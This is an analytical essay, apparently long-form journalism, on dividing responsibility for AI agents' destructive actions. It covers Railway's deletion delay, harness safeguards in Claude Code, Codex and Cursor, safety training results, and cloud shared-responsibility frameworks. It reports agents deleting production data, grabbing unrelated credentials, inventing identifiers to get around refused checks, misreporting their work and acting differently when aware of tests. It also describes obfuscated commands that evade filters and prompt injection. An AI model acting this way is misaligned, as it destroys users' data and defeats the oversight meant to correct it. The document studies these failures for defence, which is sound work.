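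But the objection assumes that the agent would have continued regardless of what it learned. The agent later explained, perhaps unreliably, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A response naming the production database would have given the model the contrary fact before anything was deleted. Another commenter, merelysounds, allowed that the agent might then have reconsidered, or might have treated the extra step as another task to complete, depending on the model and its instructions. Neither whartung nor merelysounds reports a test. whartung is probably right about a plain "Are you sure?", since it contains no new information. A preview that lists what will be deleted is more likely to prevent a factual mistake, but not to stop a model that has the facts and proceeds anyway.

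Crane wanted a code sent to a phone, which applies separation of privilege, with the token as one key and the phone as the other. This safeguard fails if the code goes to an email account the agent can read. The objection that it gets in the way of automation also came up on Hacker News, where the commenter Someone1234 wrote that if every deletion needed a person, a service might as well remove deletion from its API. Someone1234 preferred a waiting period, finer permissions and protection for the most valuable volumes.

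With a waiting period, the data will still exist the next day no matter how many times the agent confirms the deletion. Abdelwahab says Railway aims to "make the destructive thing slow" and the recoverable thing fast. This works only if the credential that deletes data can't also shorten the wait or empty the trash. Otherwise the agent can complete those steps too, and whartung's objection applies again. A service can prevent this by reserving the final purge for a separate, stronger credential. Somebody still has to notice the mistake in time, and a waiting period doesn't help with an email that has already been delivered.

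### Missing measurements

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared losses or error rates with and without these protections. The closest figures come from Anthropic's analysis of its customers' tool calls. According to a DEV Community post, 80% of the calls had at least one safeguard and 73% had a person somewhere in the loop. These percentages combine safeguards in the harness and the service, and they show how common safeguards are, not how many losses they prevented. GCVE's count of 285 vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so it does not show how often an authorised agent deletes the wrong thing.

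The case for service-side protection therefore rests on how the mechanisms work and on a few incidents. Railway could strengthen this evidence by publishing how many volumes its customers have restored since it extended the waiting period to the API. The figure would show how many unwanted deletions the change has reversed, but not how many came from agents unless Railway could identify which requests agents had sent.

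## The case for making the agent builder responsible

Railway's waiting period gives an owner time to notice a mistaken deletion, but Railway can't tell from the request that the deletion is a mistake. The agent's harness has the user's instructions, the files the agent has read and every step that led to the deletion. People who think agent builders should own the safeguard begin their argument with this difference in information.

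Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, chose some by matching their names against a pattern, and issued a delete. The credentials were valid, so the server would have had no reason to refuse. But the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the server never received the user's instructions. In another, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent also went from a credential problem to a token meant for a different job. A service can't detect such a search because it receives only the token the agent ends up using.

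The harness can also check the whole sequence of actions. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for finance agents that gives each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and adds up the last five. If the sum exceeds 1.0, a stronger model reviews the step. In one example, an attacker presses the agent to approve a suspicious invoice for 20 million yuan, and each of five steps scores 0.22. A reviewer that judged the steps separately let the attack through. With the running sum, the total reached 1.10 at the fifth step, which triggered the stronger model's review, and the agent then referred the case to a person. Over 107 attack cases, the harness cut the attackers' success rate from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate cases fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. An agent that approves so few legitimate cases even without the harness is a poor stand-in for one that a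 bank would use, so these results support the case less strongly than the mechanism does.

A single rule in a harness can cover services that its builder has never heard of. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs commands on a user's computer without network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This default would block a curl command like the one in the PocketOS case whether it was going to Railway, Akamai or a small firm with no safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't need to list each service's destructive operations. But a developer who deploys to Railway every day will probably permit Railway's address, and the network rule will then allow deletions as well as requests to list volumes.

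If agent builders owned the safeguards, services could keep carrying out deletions immediately, as existing automation expects. A script that deletes fifty test volumes every night does what its author wrote and can be tested beforehand, whereas an agent decides what to delete while it works, from an instruction that may be vague. On this view, the builder introduced that uncertainty and should resolve it before the request leaves the harness, rather than make every script's owner wait for deletions to take effect.

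### How a harness guards an action

The harness first has to work out what the proposed call would do, and the text of a shell command can be misleading. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a command that stores "rm", the standard deletion program, in a variable and then runs the variable. A filter that looks for "rm -rf" would miss this command. Yang's program, which sits between an agent and its tools, rewrites a command into several plainer versions, checks all of them and acts on the most severe result.

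The harness then applies fixed rules that permit or refuse particular kinds of call. These rules are quick and predictable, but a badly chosen one can defeat the other safeguards. For example, a rule that permits every command beginning with "python" also permits a Python program that deletes a database.

If the rules don't determine whether to allow a call, the harness can ask a person for approval or send the call to a second model. It can also run the command in a sandbox, which can limit file and network access even if the earlier checks misjudged the command.

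Finally, the harness can withhold credentials. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available during environment setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. An agent can't misuse a token it never sees, but it may also be unable to complete a step that needs the token, and somebody then has to run that step separately.

These checks work better if they share information. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAFEHARNESS* that a guard outside the harness sees a tool call but not the poisoned document that prompted it. In their design, suspicious content makes later checks stricter, and the harness restores an earlier saved state after a confirmed attack. The design cut successful attacks by about 42% on average compared with an unprotected agent, in tests where the agent was always under attack.

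### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. A later release extended the new default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

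Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review, because a project's version history usually lets the user reverse an edit. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already permits them. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at length about the calls that the first stage flagged. Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission.

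Codex runs commands without review if they stay within the limits of its sandbox, and asks for approval when a command needs more access. The user answers by default, but in the mode that OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes, a separate Codex agent answers instead. If that agent refuses, the main agent has to find a safer method or stop and ask.

Cursor combines the two approaches. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a recommended setting, also called Auto-review, that immediately runs calls on the user's allowlist, puts other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier. Cursor released Auto-review on 29 May 2026, about a month after the PocketOS deletion. A separate protection stops an agent from deleting files automatically, but it would probably not have helped PocketOS, because it covers files on the user's computer and not web requests to delete a cloud volume.

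| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review | Cursor, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading; edits inside the project; calls that narrow rules permit | Whatever the sandbox permits | Allowlisted calls; shell commands that work in the sandbox |
| What the second model can see | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results | The call, and files it chooses to read, such as a script |
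| After refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent tries another way or asks the user |
| Least restrictive setting | Bypass permissions | Full access, with no approval prompts | Run Everything |

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the second model should see. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the record its classifier reads, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore can't tell whether an agent looked up a job's identifier or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer gets both kinds of text, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. When Anthropic included the extra text, its classifier did worse on the company's test of overeager behaviour. That result supports using the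 shorter record for Anthropic's classifier, but it may not apply to OpenAI's reviewer, which is a different model with different instructions.

### People who approve by habit

An approval prompt protects the user only if somebody reads it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It takes this as a sign that many users approve without reading. The rate alone doesn't show that, because most of the proposed commands are harmless and a careful reviewer could also approve nearly all of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received, and they present this as a measure of usability. Anthropic has stronger evidence in another figure: the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude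 proposes, so they do push back when asked about the work as a whole.

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that the classifier had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

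The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. Someone guarding their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%, though how much better is unknown. But a developer who has to answer dozens of prompts a day has the same reason as the testers to stop reading them.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its staff had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so cautious people or easier tasks could explain part of the gap.

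These results strengthen the case against relying on approval prompts, the builders' older safeguard. A builder that ships only a prompt hands the duty to the deployer, who is likely to perform it badly. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did. Showing users fewer prompts might help. In a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the automatic reviewer handled the other 720. It refused seven, and four of those continued by a safer route, so only three reached a person. But even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands.

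### Planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes

Many of the most impressive results for harnesses come from tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The PocketOS case had no known attacker, so these results apply to it only indirectly.

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) automates the design of harnesses. The system drafts a written policy and the code to enforce it, for one model doing one kind of work. A reviewer that has not seen the test tasks rejects rules that depend on accidental details, such as a particular file name. The system then runs the draft on ordinary and hostile tasks and uses the failures to improve the next draft. The ordinary tasks matter because a harness could otherwise score perfectly on security by refusing everything. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, the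 resulting harness completed 82.8% of tasks and stopped every attack. CaMeL, a defence designed by experts, also stopped every attack but completed half as many tasks.

Li and colleagues' threat model covers harm from planted text or from a user who asks for something harmful, but not from an agent that misreads a reasonable request. Their other results give mixed support to the claim that one harness can cover every service. A harness for files has to inspect paths and the effects of commands, while one for finance has to keep a history of transactions, because individually permissible trades can add up to market manipulation. However, their AgentDojo harness also worked, unchanged, on tasks from a benchmark it had not been designed for.

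A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how much resistance to planted instructions depends on the model. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the checks had little left to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

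Builders do worse at catching an agent's own mistakes than at catching attacks. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar gap with artificial cases. OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions and 90.3% of overeager ones. False alarms from these checks are rare, at 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

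In most of the misses, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to overwrite the shared history, but the words can look like consent. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits justified its drawbacks. This is a problem for the argument that the harness is best placed to judge an action, because the harness has the user's words but still has to infer what the user would accept.

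The error rate rises sharply when requests are vaguer. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the intended target or the extent of the damage was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 128 scenarios and found a miss rate of 81%. Many of the missed actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The test is deliberately hard, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use. Still, Anthropic's assumption that edits inside the project are easy to reverse is too generous, because a change to a project's configuration can alter a live system at the next deployment.

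Yang's program targets accidental harm specifically, and it gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios. Yang also wrote the scenarios, so the result is better evidence that the program works as Yang intended than that it would work on other people's agents.

### When the agent finds another way

Stopping a bad action doesn't finish the task, and the agent may try to finish it another way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and measured success by the *safe success rate*, the share of attempted tasks that an agent completed correctly without breaking a safety rule. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, safeguards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. After a refusal, the agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing a user's identifier to get past an authentication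 check.

Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding rests on a single study and needs replication. The measure also counts a harmlessly stopped task as a failure, though stopping is often a good outcome when the action is irreversible. The relevant part of the finding here is the detour, because each new attempt gives the agent another chance to get a dangerous action past the harness.

Builders have designed for this. Codex tells a refused agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and Claude Code and Codex both limit repeated refusals, which is meant to catch an agent that keeps trying. Builders can also offer a permitted alternative at the moment of refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards a compliant tool call while the model is still producing it. With GPT-5, the share of runs that complied with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and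 the share of completed tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This works where someone can write precise rules, which is easier for a refund policy than for "clean up old branches".

### Checks that users switch off

Many users loosen their harness's checks. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program to run. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users permitted every command that began with "python". They argue that tiresome prompts cause this behaviour, which makes it partly the builder's fault.

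Anthropic's main reply is auto mode, because it expects that people won't disable a check that seldom interrupts them. Anthropic also suspends the broad rules while auto mode is on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's own settings file cannot switch on auto mode or the bypass setting, so someone who downloads a stranger's code doesn't inherit the stranger's choice of either one. Anthropic keeps a few prompts in every mode, including one for deleting critical folders. Employers can set stricter limits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the configuration the company uses for its own staff, which excludes full access.

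These measures help most in companies with an administrator. A founder working alone can still choose Cursor's Run Everything, which has neither a sandbox nor a classifier. A builder could remove that option, but some users would then switch to a harness that kept it.

### Commands that hide their effects

A general shell creates a harder problem, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers run to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes a folder of temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

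Cursor's classifier can open the script that a command would run, and Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge agent-written scripts by their contents. Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, goes further by running the command. It first saves a copy of the agent's environment, then records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and any network connections it attempts. A second model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the copy and gives the agent the reason.

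Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark. In 275 of them someone had planted instructions, in 174 the agent was liable to make a mistake on a reasonable request, and in 233 the request itself was dangerous given the state of the project. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Those rates combine all three kinds of task, so they don't isolate the agent's own mistakes. In a second test, they hid deletions inside tools with innocent names. Caper let through 7.8% of the harmful tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for the existing systems, and blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

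Caper works because it can undo a trial run, but it can undo only effects inside its own copy. Wu and colleagues therefore turn off outgoing network access during the trial. If an agent tried to delete a Railway volume, Caper would record the attempted connection to Railway's address and the program that made it, but it could not determine whether Railway would keep the data for 48 hours or destroy it immediately.

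## The case for training the model not to do it

Caper and the other checks in a harness evaluate a command after the model has produced it. Training can make the model less likely to produce a harmful command at all. Its main advantage is coverage, because the model takes part in every action an agent takes, on every service. The training still applies when an agent runs in Cursor's Run Everything mode, or when it finds a token for a small cloud host with no waiting period. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied its GPT-6 Astra model, describes alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour.

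A trained model can also respond sensibly to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, gives three examples of legitimate requests to an agent that can go badly wrong: raising a patient's dose of a diabetes drug to an unspecified level, freeing as much disk space as possible, and sending firefighters to a burning building. A rule that blocked risky actions could make the third case worse, since refusing to send the firefighters may be the most dangerous response.

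Training also makes agents less likely to try to get around a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after Codex's automatic reviewer has refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In a second test, where the environment gave a warning such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned them in advance. The second test covers mainly low-stakes situations.

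### How the training works

Developers teach much of this caution through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a concrete example. OpenAI had noticed that its programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made. During training, it therefore had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits while the first model worked. The first model earned a reward if it left those edits alone instead of reverting them.

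GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for the previous version and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, according to OwnYourAI, a vendor's blog that reproduces OpenAI's results. OpenAI created this test to measure the effect of the new training, so the score is good evidence that the model learned to preserve a user's edits, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a cloud volume.

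As with harnesses, a score for safety alone would favour a model that refuses every task, so developers and researchers score helpfulness separately. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools, so no real patient or file is involved. A second model reads the transcript and scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Refusing outright typically earns 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while finishing the task recklessly earns 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. An agent that notices information is missing and offers the user clear options gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. An agent that finds the information with its tools and then acts gets 3 on both.

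### Whether the caution lasts

Developers usually train a model for several goals, and later training can undo the effects of earlier training. Earlier studies of chatbots found that even harmless further training could weaken a model's refusals. Plaut tested whether the same happens to agents, using four small models that anyone can download, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4.

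Plaut had to change his original plan because all four models scored poorly on safety from the start, even though their developers had already given them safety training. Fifteen other downloadable models also scored poorly. The models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out what the right action was, so he gave the four models his own safety training, then trained them for helpfulness to see how much of their caution remained.

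Plaut used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to behave more like the better of two transcripts of the same task. The better transcript had to score at least two points higher, on safety in the safety stage and on helpfulness in the helpfulness stage. He trained on pairs from half of the tasks and tested on the other half, and repeated this with three different splits. Different evaluators scored the training data and the tests.

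Plaut compared three versions of each model to calculate how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a version trained only for helpfulness scores 1.0 on safety, one trained only for safety scores 2.5, and one trained for safety and then helpfulness scores 2.26. Safety training added 1.5 points and 1.26 of them remain, so 84% survived. Plaut's actual average was also 84%, at both training strengths he tried. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, though figures above 100% are probably noise. Helpfulness gains were much more fragile, and later safety training removed nearly all of them when he reversed the order.

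Across all the training methods, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once produced a model that fell on the same line. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, because OpenAI's larger GPT-5 outscored the original Llama model on both measures with one evaluator, by 2.62 to 1.39 for safety and 2.49 to 2.25 for helpfulness.

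Plaut tested one training method on one benchmark with models well behind the best. He also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to undo much, in which case the 84% would be weak evidence of how durable the caution was. The experiment shows that caution in agents can survive later training, but it isn't evidence that the caution in Claude or GPT-6 has survived theirs.

### What the system cards measure

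For commercial models, the best evidence is in the developers' system cards. Anthropic tests its models in simulated situations that tempt them to take destructive actions beyond what the user authorised. A model does well if it investigates the problem and finds a prudent solution, and badly if it destroys something or refuses before establishing that there is a real risk.

Failure rates have fallen quickly on what appears to be the same Anthropic test of destructive actions in production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 (the model behind the PocketOS agent) and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had models continue recorded Claude Code sessions with part of the response already written for them. In that test, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the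 time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did better on both tests, but its rate was more than twenty times higher on the second, so neither figure predicts how often a customer would lose data.

Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 scored better than Opus 4.5 on the destructive-action test but overstepped more when operating a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 took fewer risks on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but was less well aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Customers who choose a less capable model may therefore get one that is also less careful.

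OpenAI's tests of office work separate the effect of training from the effect of instructions. Models work in simulated email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous requests and similar-looking records, but every task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Share of tests with each outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
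|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For transactions, the policy improved Sol about as much as a new generation of training did. Training still deserves part of the credit, because the policy works only if the model follows it, but someone, usually the agent builder, also has to supply the policy. The results are least encouraging for payments and messages, where a soft delete can't help. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of tests, though OpenAI had deliberately made the tests difficult.

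OpenAI also tried to estimate how the models behave in ordinary work. It had Sol and Astra each redo the last turn of 54,218 past tasks that its own employees had given Codex, using simulated tools, and a monitor graded the results. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) as severe, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The PocketOS agent did something similar with Crane's token.

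The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. This result weakens the claim that a trained model can handle cases nobody foresaw, since Astra's behaviour depended heavily on whether the instructions addressed internet access.

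In all these tests, a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts on the destructive-action test, mostly because of inconsistencies in the simulated tools. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of samples at the higher reasoning settings, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI checked its Codex simulation by leaving out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This supports the comparison, but the check can't detect cases where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

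### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model went beyond what users had authorised without checking back with them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, which credits the Wall Street Journal with the first report, adds that the model tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

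Users want agents that finish their tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Plaut's small models showed a similar trade-off, which suggests that it may have contributed to the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

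The decision partly supports the case for training, because OpenAI measured the problem before release and gave up a launch over it, which protected every customer of every service at once. But it also shows that a model's caution doesn't automatically carry over to the next version. A tool provider that had relied on Astra's good results would have had no say in whether Astra's successor kept them. The model also sometimes misreported what it had done, which would make it harder for an owner to notice a mistaken deletion within Railway's 48 hours.

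### Failures that training leaves

Astra's rate of destructive actions is low, but 0.063% still amounts to about one severe flag in every 1,600 tasks. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, collects complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, who runs the company OthersideAI, reported that the model had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model ran destructive tests without being asked. According to the post, every reported deletion happened with full access and no sandbox. If so, the model failed when training is supposed to matter most, after the user has turned off all other safeguards.

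The service can't confirm which model is calling, because the same token works for Astra, an unmodified Llama model or a shell script. Even if harnesses added the model's name to each request, anyone could send a false name, so Railway can't drop its own protections just because good models rarely delete the wrong thing.

A model may also lack facts that training can't supply, such as which of a company's volumes holds the live database or whether a host keeps deleted data. Defenders of training can reply that better models ask and check more often. In Plaut's example of the diabetes drug, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose of 1,500 milligrams twice a day and overwrote an existing order. After safety training, given the same request, it asked the user for the dose. Checking could also have helped in the PocketOS case, because an agent that looked up the call in Railway's documentation could have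 found the warning that the deletion was permanent.

An agent can check for an answer only if somebody has recorded it where the agent can read it, and it can get a reply only if somebody is there to give one. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). GPT-6.1 Astra was the more capable model, yet it checked with users less.

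Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Giving the model more information wouldn't prevent those actions, but getting it to deliberate more might. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes an Anthropic experiment on Mythos Preview in which artificially strengthening internal patterns associated with caution and rigour made the model reason for longer and act less destructively. Strengthening patterns associated with calm and relaxation had the opposite effect.

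A model that asks more questions relies more on users, who approved the dangerous command in most of Anthropic's trials. The wording of the question may matter, because a user can approve "Run this command?" out of habit but has to think at least briefly to answer "Which of these two volumes holds your customers' data?"

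## The case for dividing the duty, as cloud computing did

A model's question helps only if the user answers it, and Railway's waiting period helps only if the owner reads the restoration email. Supporters of dividing the duty propose writing down each party's part before anything goes wrong. They point to cloud computing, where providers and customers already divide security work in writing.

*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece in Security Boulevard by someone at a security company, explains the motive for dividing the duty. The writer's colleagues reported flaws they had found in several AI tools, and almost every vendor replied that the flaw was not its problem. The vendors accepted responsibility for the AI model itself, but treated planted instructions, browser flaws and user error as outside their security programmes. The piece describes similar confusion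 when companies first moved their work to the cloud, and credits the cloud's shared responsibility model with ending it.

### How cloud providers divide security

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides security duties with its customers under a *shared responsibility model*, which it summarises as security "of" the cloud versus security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that runs its services. The customer protects what it puts there, including its data, and decides who can reach that data.

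Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the division of duties depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual server on Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) has to install security updates for the server's operating system, manage the applications on it and configure its firewall. For a customer who keeps files in Simple Storage Service (S3), AWS runs the operating system, and the customer has to manage only the files and their permissions. Some duties fall to both sides, such as fixing flaws, which AWS does for its infrastructure and EC2 customers do for their own systems.

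Google Cloud describes the same shift across three types of service. With rented infrastructure, such as servers and storage, the customer does most of the security work. With a platform on which customers run their own programs, the provider and customer share more of it. With finished software, such as an email service, the provider does most of it. In all three, the provider is responsible for the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for its access policies and data.

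Under this rule, PocketOS would be responsible for most of the April deletion, because the token controlled access and the database was the customer's data. That is reasonable for leaving the token in a file the agent could read. It is less reasonable for the lack of a delay before deletion, because a customer can't change how Railway's API handles deletions. Neither AWS nor Google Cloud lists a duty to protect customers from valid requests they did not intend.

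### Shared fate

Google Cloud itself criticizes the shared responsibility model, which it says "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". A customer has to understand every service it uses and every setting on each one, and the settings keep changing. Google Cloud says most cloud breaches result directly from customers' misconfigurations. In ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud says the model's boundaries are too rigid and can leave gaps.

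Google Cloud's alternative is *shared fate*, in which the provider tries to help the customer do its part well. The phrase was in use by November 2021, when *Evolution of Cloud Security* (Cano, 2021) reported a conversation with a Google Cloud executive. Google Cloud publishes ready-made configurations with its security recommendations already switched on. It also works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, so that customers can send them data about their security settings and get a quote for cover.

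Shared fate reassigns few duties, since Google Cloud still makes customers responsible for their data and access policies. Google Cloud also uses it to sell products. But the criticism behind it is useful here, especially for incidents. Google Cloud concedes that when something goes wrong, the parties' responsibilities "aren't easily defined" and the customer often needs close help from the provider. Crane, for instance, depended on Railway to recover his data.

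### Two frameworks for agents

Two industry groups published divisions of responsibility for AI agents in 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards body OASIS, and its contributors include Anthropic, Cisco, IBM and Meta. Its governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) on 22 June.

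| | CoSAI's framework | Agent 3SRM |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Five | Ten |
| Roles | Eight | Five, plus an Agent Owner |
| Main rule | Exactly one accountable party for each activity | The Agent Owner answers for everything the agent does and can't delegate this |
| Detail | Tables of duties for each layer | 247 control objectives, shared among the five roles |
| Who must prevent a destructive action | Mainly the company that supplies the agent's runtime software, with support from the application's developer | The Agent Owner answers for it; the controls belong to the five roles |
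| The outside service the agent acts on | No role | No separate role |

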